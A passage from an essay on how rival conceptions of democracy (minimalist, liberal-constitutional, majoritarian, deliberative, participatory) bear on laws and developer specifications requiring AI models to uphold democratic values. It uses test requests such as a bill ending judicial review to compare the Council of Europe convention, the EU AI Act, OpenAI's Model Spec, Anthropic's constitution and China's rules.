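# Which Democracy? Rival Conceptions of Democracy in Requirements That AI Uphold Democratic Values

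## Why a rule about democracy needs a definition of democracy

A democratic-values mandate is a law, treaty, code or company rule that requires artificial intelligence systems to respect, protect or promote democracy. Legislators, international bodies and AI developers have written such rules but have rarely said what they mean by "democracy". Political theorists have offered several definitions and still disagree about them. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have to answer particular requests, so this disagreement becomes a practical problem when someone has to train one to follow the rule.

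Suppose a fairly elected government asks a model to draft a bill ending judicial review, the constitutional court's power to strike down laws. A model required to uphold democracy could draft the bill, since voters chose this government and can remove it, while nobody elected the judges. The United Kingdom's courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and few people think this makes the country undemocratic. The model could also decline, since a majority in office can use its laws to silence critics or rewrite the rules of the next election, and the court may be the only body able to stop it. A careful person could sincerely call either response the democratic one. The model needs a view of what democracy is to choose between them, and a requirement to uphold democracy doesn't provide one unless it defines the term.

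### From a rule to a model's behavior

A statute affects how a model behaves only when a developer puts it into practice, usually beginning with a model specification, a document in which the developer states how its models should behave. Two public examples are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for the Claude models. OpenAI rules out using its models for "eroding participation in civic processes", and Anthropic wants Claude to preserve "democratic institutions".

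Examples make the general words in a rule more precise. Beside many of its rules, OpenAI prints a request, an answer that complies with the rule and an answer that violates it. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it favors hard prompts near a decision boundary. Under its rule against manipulating the political views of particular people, for example, a model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, addressed to everyone, but not a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. A reader learns what "manipulate" means here mostly by seeing which answers comply and which violate the rule.

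Developers also use the specification in training. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write conversations in which the document might matter, write responses that fit it, and rank possible responses. Training on this synthetic data makes responses that fit the constitution more likely. People or other models, called graders, can also score answers against a written standard. Developers can use the scores in training, or in testing to find where a model departs from its specification. Refusal policies set which requests a model must decline and who, if anyone, can change that. In OpenAI's scheme, developers and users cannot override a "root" rule, but context can override a "guideline."

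When the court bill goes through this process, someone has to write the example and label the drafted bill as compliant or violating. If it is labeled a violation, the synthetic conversations will include variations of it (a bill to lower the judges' retirement age, a bill to require a two-thirds vote of the bench), the graders will mark down answers that help, and the model will learn to shield courts from elected governments. If it is labeled compliant, the model will learn that election winners may reshape courts. Either way, the writer has picked a conception of democracy, perhaps without noticing. If the writer leaves the case out, some user will still make the request, and the model will extrapolate from whatever examples it did get, with results the developer may not have intended.

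OpenAI rejects the idea that a sufficiently capable model could work out for itself what the instruction "be helpful and safe" requires. Intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but OpenAI argues that in ethics intelligence alone "does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". The same seems true of the court bill, since the two sides could agree on every fact about the court, the government and the bill and still disagree about what democracy requires.

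Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. When its constitution uses an ethical term without specifying it, Anthropic generally intends the term to mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context". This works well when normal usage is consistent, but usage of "democratic" is divided on the court bill. Anthropic's own tests for legitimate power also conflict there, because they count winning elections as a fair way to gain power and courts as a check on it.

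A little evidence suggests that developers can assume a shared understanding least in politics. When OpenAI compared its specification with input from the public, the two largely agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They differed mostly on the limits of acceptable speech, including political content. The comparison concerned what models should say, so it is only indirect evidence of what people take democracy to be.

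### Concept and conception

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes democracy as government in which political power belongs to the people and not to a monarch or a small ruling group. Hardly anyone disputes this. It is the concept of democracy, the idea shared by everyone who uses the word. A conception is a detailed account of what makes a government democratic: who the people are, how they exercise their power, and what, if anything, may limit it. The paper notes that some conceptions stress the contest among leaders for votes, others the pressure of organized interests, and others the procedures by which a society decides. A mandate that contains only the concept rules out monarchy and oligarchy, but it does not settle the dispute over the court bill, because both sides want the people to rule.

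Arguments about AI already use "democracy" in conflicting senses. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, distinguishes a "pluralist" democracy, which gives people of very different beliefs some control and some vetoes, from a "homogenizing" one, which imposes the majority's values on everybody. In Masley's example, residents of a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim vote on everything that gets built. The Muslims want to build a mosque and would probably lose the vote. Masley considers this a failure of democracy. The labels favor that conclusion, since a supporter of majority rule would not call it "homogenizing". But the example does show that two people can both appeal to democracy while defending opposite decisions about the mosque.

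Nobody has settled the matter by agreeing on a definition, and the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) proposed in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that for some concepts nobody can. He called these concepts essentially contested, meaning that their proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". His example is an invented sport, something like skittles, in which the team that plays best is the champion, but there are no points or judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. Each team's supporters sincerely call their own side the champions. They are all talking about the same game, but no general principle could show that speed matters more than direction.

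Gallie gives five conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use the word to praise an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. What counts as achieving it must be open to revision in unpredictable ways as circumstances change. Finally, each side must know that others contest its usage and have some appreciation of the others' criteria.

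Democracy is one of Gallie's examples. Gallie writes that some people give priority to the power of a majority of citizens to choose and remove governments. Others give priority to the equal chance of every citizen, whatever their race, creed or sex, to reach political office, and still others to the continuous active participation of citizens at all levels of political life. All three are part of what people admire about democracy, but people disagree about how to rank them.

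Gallie added two further conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a muddled one, where people use one word for several things and could end the confusion by naming each separately. The rival users must all derive their usage from an original exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many movements claim the French Revolution as an inspiration. Gallie admits that this is vague and is unsure about the last condition, since rivalry over the word may do more to inflame conflicts than to improve democracy. Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu (2006), in *Essentially contested concepts*, later examined Gallie's seven criteria and applied them to democracy at length.

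The case for defining "democracy" in a mandate holds whether or not Gallie is right that the concept is essentially contested. If he is, research cannot establish a correct definition, and whoever writes the rule must choose one or tell the model to set out the rivals. If the word is merely ambiguous, the writer must still say which sense applies. Gallie's account does affect how much is at stake in the choice. Marossi (2021), in *Conceptual Disputes in Political Theory*, reads it as covering concepts for which a dispute about meaning is also a dispute about wider values and worldviews. On that reading, a developer who picks a definition of democracy is taking a political position, even if the document looks technical.

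Gallie argues that even in an endless dispute, a good argument can have force for people it fails to convert, and can make it reasonable for someone who is wavering to change sides. So the rival conceptions of democracy are worth hearing at their strongest, even if none will ever win outright.

### Five conceptions of democracy

Five conceptions cover most of what theorists have defended and most of what a mandate might plausibly mean.

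- On the minimalist electoral conception, democracy is a system in which citizens choose their rulers, and can remove them, in competitive elections. Other institutions matter to democracy only so far as such elections depend on them.
- On the liberal-constitutional conception, democracy is elected government limited by rights, courts and the separation of powers. A government that breaks through those limits damages democracy even if most voters support it.
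- On the majoritarian conception, democracy is the rule of the majority of equal citizens, and no unelected body has the last word.
- On the deliberative conception, democratic decisions are legitimate when they come out of free and equal public reasoning. A count of votes does not suffice if citizens had no real chance to hear and answer one another's reasons.
- On the participatory conception, democracy requires citizens to take part directly and continually in decisions, beyond voting for representatives.

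The five conceptions overlap a good deal, and many people hold a mixture. All five give competitive elections some role, so they exclude a one-party state that calls itself a democracy. Not everyone who uses the word would accept that restriction. Gallie thought it confused to treat the power to vote a government out as an absolute requirement everywhere. In Gallie's view, a society with a high degree of equality and participation might respond to popular opinion without any constitutional means of removing its whole government. Any agreement among the five therefore covers only some of the ways the word is used.

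### Refuse, promote, treat as contested

A conception of democracy can affect a model's behavior in three ways. The model may refuse a request. It may promote something without being asked, as when a user wants the weather for election day and the model adds polling station hours. Or it may treat a matter as contested and set out several views without taking a side. Much of the time it will do none of these and simply help.

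A requirement to "uphold democracy" could mean refusing to help undermine it or actively promoting it, and these differ more than the phrase suggests. Anthropic makes this distinction clearly for its hard constraints, the few things Claude must never do whatever its instructions. They restrict Claude's own actions and set no goals for it to advance. Under these constraints, Claude must never assist an attack with biological weapons, but it isn't required to prevent one. Someone drafting a democratic-values mandate faces the same choice. Requiring a model to refuse to help rig an election is much more modest than requiring it to strengthen elections wherever it can.

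Treating some matters as contested also requires deciding which ones are. By default, OpenAI has its models present the considerations on whether euthanasia should be legal without taking a stance, but say plainly that slavery is wrong. Summerfield and colleagues observe that developers have to decide when a model should take sides and when it should acknowledge conflicting perspectives. A model also cannot always stay neutral. It can answer a question about judicial review by laying out both positions, but if a government asks it for a bill on the subject, it either drafts the bill or does not. Even if it attaches objections, the government still gets its draft. Gallie made a similar point about people, who may wish to stay uncommitted between rival uses of a concept but find that the demands of living do not allow it.

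### Eight test requests

Comparing the conceptions takes a fixed set of cases. These are the eight:

1. messages that give some voters a false polling date;
2. a plan to postpone an election;
3. a law requiring the press to hold licenses;
4. a plan by officials to stall an elected government's program;
5. thousands of individually tailored campaign messages;
6. an unlawful sit-in;
7. the bill ending the constitutional court's power to strike down laws;
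8. the question "Is this country a democracy?"

A model built on any of the five conceptions would refuse the first request, though for different reasons. The messages might go to districts that favor the opposition and give the day after the vote as election day. On the minimalist electoral conception, they disable the one mechanism that makes the system democratic, since voters who turn up a day late cannot remove anyone from office. On the liberal-constitutional conception, they deprive particular citizens of a right that no campaign may take from them. On the majoritarian conception, they distort the count, so it no longer shows what the majority of equal citizens wanted. On the deliberative conception, a lie that works only while its targets fail to recognize it has no place in public reasoning. On the participatory conception, they keep people from voting, which is the least demanding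 form of participation.

The date of an election is a fact that doesn't depend on which conception of democracy one holds, so a model with access to the correct date can recognize a false one without a theory of democracy. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now gives users in the United States registration rules, deadlines and voting locations that the organization Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials.

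The request is an easy test for the same reason. Even a model with no mandate to uphold democratic values would probably refuse it, because developers already train their models not to help with illicit acts. The messages are a deception meant to harm the people who receive them, and in many places they are a crime.

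## What existing laws and company rules say democracy is

Giving voters a false polling date is wrong under any conception of democracy, but the answers to the other seven test requests depend on what "democracy" means in a given rule. Existing rules clarify this only a little. They usually use "democracy" or "democratic processes" alongside a more specific phrase, such as judicial independence or voting behavior, and that phrase is the best clue to the conception behind the rule.

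The rules also differ in whom they address. A treaty obliges governments to take measures, while the European Union's AI Act obliges companies to assess their products, keep records and reduce risks. Neither specifies what a language model should do when a government asks it for the court bill. Developers, rather than legislatures, write the documents that instruct models.

### A treaty for states

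The longest description of democracy in any of these texts is in an explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council has 46 member states, is separate from the European Union and is best known for its human rights court. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect once five have done so, including at least three Council members.

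Article 5 deals with democracy. Its first paragraph requires each state to take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Its second paragraph requires measures to protect democratic processes, including fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The examples in the first paragraph are liberal-constitutional and those in the second are deliberative. Neither paragraph mentions elections, though the minimalist conception defines democracy entirely by them.

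The drafters concede in the explanatory report "the lack of a commonly agreed upon definition" of democratic institutions and processes. They say the phrase refers to systems of government with the basic features common to all democratic countries. This definition is circular, because one must already know which countries are democratic to find out what they have in common. The drafters had little trouble defining "artificial intelligence system", for which they adopted a text from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

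In place of a definition, they listed eight things that AI might endanger and that states "may wish to focus" on:

1. the separation of executive, legislative and judicial powers;
2. checks and balances among those branches, including effective oversight of the executive;
3. where it applies, a balanced division of powers between levels of government;
4. political pluralism, meaning free expression, association and assembly, independent media, a range of parties, and fair access to public debate;
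5. participation, through free and fair elections and other meaningful forms of civil and political participation;
6. majority rule together with respect for the rights of political minorities;
7. the rule of law and access to justice;
8. judicial independence.

Five of the eight items are purely liberal-constitutional: separation of powers, checks and balances, levels of government, the rule of law and judicial independence. Pluralism and majority rule are partly liberal-constitutional. Pluralism includes the party competition that a minimalist wants and the public debate that a deliberative theorist wants, but the drafters write that the protection of rights ensures it "in large part". Majority rule appears only with a condition that a majoritarian would not want in the definition. Participation is the only item with no liberal-constitutional element. One part of it would satisfy a minimalist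 and the other a participatory theorist.

The exact count matters little. The drafters could have included judicial independence in the separation of powers, which would have left seven items, four of them purely liberal-constitutional. But the list would lean the same way however it was divided, and elections would still make up only half of one item.

The list doesn't quite settle the dispute over the court bill, because none of its eight items mentions a court's power to strike down laws. Judges can be fully independent without that power, as British judges are, and the only oversight the list specifies is of the executive, not the legislature. In a country that already has a constitutional court, ending its powers would plausibly weaken checks and balances. The government could reply that it is carrying out majority rule and leaving minority rights in statute. The list supports the court's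 defenders more than the government, but a lawyer could use it to argue either side.

The items can also conflict, and the drafters did not rank them. When officials stall an elected government's program, they may be providing oversight of the executive or frustrating majority rule. An unlawful sit-in is political participation but also a breach of the rule of law. The list fits Gallie's account of contested concepts fairly well.

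The report also offers something closer to a theory. The Council of Europe writes that the integrity of democracy rests on two assumptions about individuals: that they have agency (the capacity to form an opinion and act on it) and influence (the capacity to affect "decisions made on their behalf"). The deliberative conception protects agency. The definition of influence assumes that representatives make the decisions, whereas on the participatory conception citizens should make many of them themselves. The report mentions defenses against foreign cyberattacks on elections and measures against disinformation as ways to protect free opinion. It adds that Article 5 does not change existing standards on free expression, including those on political advertising. So a state could not cite Article 5 as a new legal ground for banning individually tailored campaign messages.

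Even if this treaty defined democracy precisely, the definition would affect language models only indirectly. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, including nearly all developers of language models, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary measures. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defense. The explanatory report, by its own terms, is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

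### Duties on companies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies directly. Article 3 defines 68 terms, including "deep fake", but not democracy. According to Article 1, the Act is meant to protect, among other things, "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter, including democracy". This wording is odd, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains rights to vote and to stand in certain elections but no right called democracy. It also classes democracy as a right, whereas a majoritarian thinks of democracy as a power that citizens exercise together and that individual rights may restrict.

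The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law but aren't binding, seem to reflect a different idea of democracy. In one place they refer to "democratic processes, civic discourse and electoral processes". If each of these terms means something different, democracy includes more than elections, and part of it is public discussion.

The Act's most concrete provision on democracy is in Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. This is close to the minimalist electoral conception, since it protects only the vote. Including referendums goes slightly beyond that conception, because a referendum decides an issue rather than who rules. High-risk systems are legal, so a company may sell software for swaying voters if it manages the risks, documents the system and allows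 for human oversight.

Point 8(b) excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organizing a campaign's logistics. The exclusion is evidently based on the idea that the danger lies in direct contact between the machine and the voter. It might therefore also cover software that only selects which voters receive which leaflet, although such software determines what each voter is told.

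Most language models fall outside point 8(b) for another reason. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and the provider of a general chatbot does not normally intend it to influence elections. A campaign that asks the chatbot for thousands of individually tailored messages is using it for a purpose the provider never advertised. The Act transfers a provider's duties to a business that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use, but someone would have to discover the campaign and prove what it was doing.

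*Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), by the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organizations that support democracy, makes the fullest criticism along these lines. It argues that the Act names democracy as a main objective but defines its categories so narrowly that most AI used in elections escapes them. Intent is hard to prove for a system with many uses. The Act also bans certain manipulative techniques outright, and some political microtargeting could arguably fall under that ban, but only if someone shows significant harm and a direct causal link to the system. The harm requirement suits elections badly. A voter tricked into staying home by a message has lost one vote, which may not look like significant harm to that person, even if thousands of such losses decide the result.

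The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as those in point 8(b). The proposal did not change the wording about elections.

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply more directly to language models. To help developers comply with them, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. The Code's objectives include promoting democracy, but it mentions democracy-related risks only under the heading "harmful manipulation". Signatories must assess and reduce the risk that their models enable "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. According to the Code, such capabilities could undermine democratic processes.

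This is close to a deliberative conception. The Code describes damage to democracy as the distortion of people's beliefs before they vote, and it emphasizes influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A lie about a candidate's record would count as damage even if the votes were cast and tallied perfectly. A law licensing the press, or a plan to postpone an election, would not clearly count, since neither has to distort anyone's beliefs.

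The word "distortion" is hard to interpret because the Code lists persuasion alongside deception, and every campaign tries to persuade large populations. A developer can't tell a distorted belief from one that has simply changed without a view of how citizens ought to form their beliefs. Deliberative theorists offer such a view, while a strict minimalist might say that voters can believe what they like for any reason, as long as they can vote the government out. The Code's vocabulary presupposes the deliberative answer, but developers have to work out what that answer is.

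The European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the mention of democratic processes but called the framing "too vague". It wanted a separate risk category for civic discourse and electoral processes, like the one the EU's Digital Services Act already has for very large online platforms. It also named threats that a developer could look for: messages that discourage turnout, invented news about candidates or voting procedures, forged election records, the marginalization of some voices in public debate, and government use of AI that nobody outside can inspect. It complained that when the Commission produced the Code, only 11 percent of participants represented civil society, while nearly half came from industry. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did.

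The criticism of vagueness seems right, but the proposed remedy would fix only part of the problem. A developer can test whether a model will forge election records without deciding what democracy is, because forgery threatens democracy under all five conceptions. The network's list mixes conceptions much as the Council of Europe's does, since the marginalization of voices is a deliberative or participatory concern and government that can't be inspected is mostly a liberal-constitutional one. Nothing on the list covers the court bill. More detailed lists of threats make a rule easier to apply where people already agree, but they don't resolve the disputed requests.

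The clearest case of "democratic values" as a general term of approval comes from the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Under its AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, everyone who develops or operates AI should respect the rule of law, human rights, and "democratic and human-centred values". Examples include equality, freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy, diversity, fairness, social justice and labor rights. The list leaves out voting, parties and majorities, so a benevolent monarch could honor most of it. If the list implies any of the five conceptions, it is the liberal-constitutional one without the elected government. The Principles are only a recommendation, and nobody can be fined for ignoring them.

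### Instructions to models

OpenAI's Model Spec contains many sentences that begin "the model must not", while these texts contain none. The Model Spec's best-known phrase about democracy does not take that form.

The commitment against "eroding participation in civic processes" is one of the document's red-line principles, in which OpenAI says "We will not allow our models to be used" for this. The principles appear in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers. In its 2026 account of the document, OpenAI explains that such opening material does not directly instruct the model, though it should help resolve ambiguities in the instructions that follow. The company describes the red lines as public commitments about how it trains and deploys its models. A customer could hold OpenAI to the phrase, at least in public argument, but it is not a rule for a model to apply when it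 receives the court bill.

The phrase sounds participatory, but how participatory it is depends on the meaning of "civic processes," which OpenAI does not define there. If the term covers only voting, registering and serving on juries, the red line protects little more than a minimalist would. If it also covers petitions, public consultations and protests, the red line protects much of what a participatory theorist cares about. On either reading, the commitment rules out using a model to drive people away from civic life but does not require the model to draw anybody in.

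The rule against targeted political manipulation, a root rule in the October 2025 text, does bind the model. It covers demographic groups as well as individuals. In OpenAI's example, the model should decline a request for posts that would stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain by playing on their economic anxieties. A model that follows the rule would also refuse to write the thousands of individually tailored campaign messages.

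In a subtler example, a 41-year-old father of two intends to vote for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information relevant to his interests and the general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring its persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason is practical, since anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The result is still a fairly deliberative picture of politics, in which persuasion may use arguments fit for everyone but not arguments built around one person's weak points. It goes further than many deliberative theorists would, since this man asked to hear the other side and canvassers routinely adapt what they say to the person at the door.

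Other restrictions apply to customers and are never given to the model as instructions. OpenAI's usage policies, as the 2025 Model Spec describes them, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including political messages at scale. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would rely instead on its terms of service and monitoring. OpenAI also closes accounts after misuse. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel and its "sovereignty" index, which portrayed Russia favorably. OpenAI defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind them. This definition again reflects a concern with honest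 public argument. The campaign seems to have reached few people, and OpenAI did not need to show that it had changed any votes.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 text on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, five values now organize the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Democracy is not one of them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the approach much the same.

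The value of human agency comes closest to a democratic one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That resembles the Council of Europe's "agency", and a participatory theorist would welcome it, but it concerns individuals and does not specify how they should decide anything together. Mowshowitz quotes a warning in the new text against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". This implies that society should choose for itself, but the five conceptions differ on whether it should do so through a parliament, a court or a citizens' assembly.

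OpenAI's rules make objectivity the default on political questions. The company wrote in March 2026 that only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override this default, and promised never to deliberately compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in ChatGPT. The October version keeps a strong default of this kind. 林 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that users and developers may ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they want to hear. A person who asks whether their country is a democracy should therefore get the same answer whichever party they seem to support.

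Neither the red lines nor the manipulation rule mentions courts, the separation of powers or a free press, so a model that followed them would probably draft the court bill. One of OpenAI's examples supports this reading, since it expects a model to write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification. Anthropic's constitution for Claude would give the model more reason to hesitate, because it calls for preserving democratic institutions and treats courts as a check on power. Guidance from two leading developers could therefore produce different responses to the same bill, yet both companies could describe their models as respecting democracy.

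Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples in the new Model Spec have "overdetermined answers", because several considerations point the same way, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. One such example, a letter exploiting a neighbor's insecurities, was also in the older version. An example about a constitutional court would teach far more, but OpenAI would have to take a side to write it. Mowshowitz's criticism applies to this whole group of texts.

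Even a clear instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies. For the main scores, each model judged how well its own answers complied with its developer's published rules. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on the rule on political manipulation, even though that rule included examples.

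### Democracy as a core socialist value

China literally has a democratic-values mandate for AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers and users of public AI services to uphold the "core socialist values". Democracy is second on the Communist Party's list of twelve, after prosperity. The list also includes freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law, and is hard to distinguish from the OECD's by wording alone.

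The same article of the Measures forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. China's constitution makes the leadership of the Communist Party the defining feature of that system, so voters have no lawful way to replace the party in power. Under the government's conception of democracy, which it calls "whole-process people's democracy", a system is democratic when it consults the people throughout and serves their interests. This fits none of the five conceptions because it does not require competitive elections.

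Chinese authorities have also gone further than European ones in turning values into tests. A technical document issued in February 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee requires each provider to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The provider must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, some of them about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. The provider writes the questions, but the committee supplies the categories of risk, which include subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image under the heading "core socialist values". Developers in China therefore know fairly well what the rule demands, but they learn very little of this from the word "democracy".

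### The texts compared

| Text | Phrase | Who is bound | Conception implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI convention, Article 5(1) | "separation of powers", "judicial independence" | States that ratify | Liberal-constitutional |
| AI convention, Article 5(2) | "public debate", "freely form opinions" | States that ratify | Deliberative |
| Explanatory report, Council of Europe | Eight features of democratic government | Nobody; it guides states | Mainly liberal-constitutional, with parts of the other four |
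| EU AI Act, Article 1 | "fundamental rights [...] including democracy" | Nobody directly; it states the Act's purpose | Liberal-constitutional |
| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 8(b) | "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" | Companies that provide or deploy systems intended for this | Minimalist electoral |
| EU Code of Practice | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Developers that sign | Deliberative |
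| OECD AI Principles | "democratic and human-centred values" | Nobody legally; a recommendation | Liberal-constitutional, without the elections |
| Model Spec red line, OpenAI | "eroding participation in civic processes" | OpenAI, by its own promise | Participatory, or minimalist electoral if read narrowly |
| Model Spec rule on manipulation, OpenAI | "manipulate the political views" | OpenAI's models | Deliberative |
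| Anthropic's constitution | "democratic institutions" | Claude models | Liberal-constitutional |
| China's Interim Measures | "core socialist values" | Providers and users of public AI services in mainland China | None of the five |

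## The minimalist electoral conception: protect elections and little else

The EU AI Act's entry on systems meant to influence an election or referendum protects the vote but leaves out nearly everything on the Council of Europe's list. On the minimalist electoral conception, this is about right, because competitive elections are all that makes a system democratic. Justice, equality and good policy may matter more than democracy, but they are separate from it.

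### Schumpeter against the will of the people

The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* (1942), wanted to replace an eighteenth-century theory. According to that theory, any reasonable person can recognize the common good, so the people share a common will and elect representatives to carry it out. Schumpeter thought each step failed. People disagree about ultimate values and cannot settle such disagreements by argument. Even when everyone shares a goal, such as health, they disagree about particular measures, such as vaccination. Without a common good on which opinions converge, he saw no reason to expect a single popular will.

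He was nearly as doubtful about individual wills. Voters would need definite wishes, a grasp of the facts and some independence from propaganda, and advertisers had already shown how easily they could shape what people want. Nor would clear individual wishes necessarily add up to a decision that people like. Napoleon's religious settlement of 1801–02 was very popular in France, but Schumpeter doubted that an elected assembly could have reached it, since neither the anticlericals nor the fervent Catholics could have compromised that far. (William Riker later based a related doubt on voting cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.)

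So Schumpeter reversed the order. Voters produce a government, and the government decides the issues. The system is democratic if leaders gain power through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". An observer can usually check whether such a struggle takes place, which is much easier than finding out what the people want. A country whose king picks the ministers is not democratic by this standard, however popular he is.

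This leaves a gap. If voters are as confused as Schumpeter believed, it isn't obvious why anyone should respect their choice of rulers.

### Removing rulers without bloodshed

In *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) defended elections without assuming that voters are wise. He wanted political theorists to ask how a state can get rid of bad rulers without violence, rather than who should rule, the question they had asked since Plato. He considered dismissal by majority vote the best method anyone has found, though the majority will often be wrong.

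The minimalist conception also gives a reason why the people may not vote for a dictator, which is hard to explain if democracy means that they have a right to rule. Popper holds that no majority, however large, may give up the rule of law that lets voters dismiss a government. A model built on this view would refuse to help a president abolish elections even if 80 percent of the country wanted them abolished.

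The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), explained why the method might work at all. An army or a mass movement that loses an election could fight instead of going home. To isolate the reason it might not, Przeworski imagines that a coin toss chooses the government, so that rulers have no incentive to please anyone. The winner takes a share *x* of whatever there is to divide, more than half, and the loser gets the rest. At the end of the term they toss again. The loser accepts defeat if

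(1 − *x*) + *V* > *R*

where *V* is the present value to the loser of continuing under democracy after this term, and *R* is the expected value of fighting now.

Suppose, for example, that 100 units are divided each term and the winner takes 70. Each term counts for four-fifths as much as the one before, so all future terms together count as much as four terms now. A loser with an even chance at every later election expects 50 units a term. That makes *V* 200, and accepting defeat is worth 30 + 200 = 230. Fighting offers an even chance of seizing all 100 units for good, which is worth 500, and otherwise yields nothing. It uses up 60 units either way, so it is worth 250 − 60 = 190, and the loser accepts defeat. Now suppose the government changes the rules and the loser's chance at each later election drops to 10 percent. The loser then expects only 34 units a term, so accepting defeat is worth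 166, less than fighting. Fighting is the better choice whenever that chance is below 25 percent.

Winners face a similar choice. They could cancel the next toss, but they may do better by risking defeat than by provoking a revolt.

Voting provides information that a coin toss does not. When people are about equally strong, the vote count roughly predicts who would win a fight. Przeworski admits that this no longer holds once professionals fight the wars, but votes still reveal who would rebel and over what.

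Przeworski's evidence is that democracies survive under particular conditions. Those with incomes below $1,000 a head lasted about eight years on average, and none had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055 (both in 1985 dollars). Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the legislature. This fits the theory reasonably well, since a dominant party leaves its rivals little prospect of winning later. But these patterns also mean that elections alone are not enough to keep the peace, as he concedes.

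### Where minimalism stops being minimal

A contest for votes needs more than ballots. Robert Dahl, who used the word "polyarchy" for the real political systems that come closest to the democratic ideal, held that citizens need opportunities to form preferences, to express them to one another and to have them weighed equally. Levitsky and Way, in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), describe the "procedural minimum" that many political scientists have drawn from Dahl:

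- free, fair and competitive elections;
- a vote for every adult;
- broad freedom of speech, press and association;
- no unelected authority, such as an army or a monarch, that limits elected officials' power to govern.

The minimalist conception protects political freedoms because elections need them. Voters can't punish failures they never hear about, and an opposition can't offer itself as a replacement if it can't hold meetings. Schumpeter noted that open competition for office normally brings considerable press freedom, though he thought the connection was loose. Przeworski (2024) accepts in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* that the conception, with all its prerequisites, is "not so 'minimal.'"

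The minimalist conception can still be narrower than its rivals if it protects a freedom only where losing that freedom would make the government harder to remove. It would then rule out a ban on opposition newspapers but not a ban on abortion. Whether it ruled out press licensing would depend on the law's details, since a minister who can withhold licenses from critics controls what voters learn, while automatic registration changes little. Przeworski asks whether the Polish government led by the Law and Justice party was antidemocratic when it restricted abortion and opposed gay rights, policies that he says won majorities in reasonably free elections. By the minimalist standard it wasn't, whatever else was wrong with those policies. The research project V-Dem similarly scores electoral democracy separately from liberal democracy.

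Some measures remain hard to classify. Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey both made it easier for citizens abroad to vote. Each spoke of extending rights and evidently hoped to gain votes. Erdoğan did, while Berlusconi's plan backfired. A model asked to draft such a bill should probably do so, because the result cannot be known in advance and treating a selfish motive as sufficient grounds for refusal would rule out many ordinary reforms.

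### What the model would do

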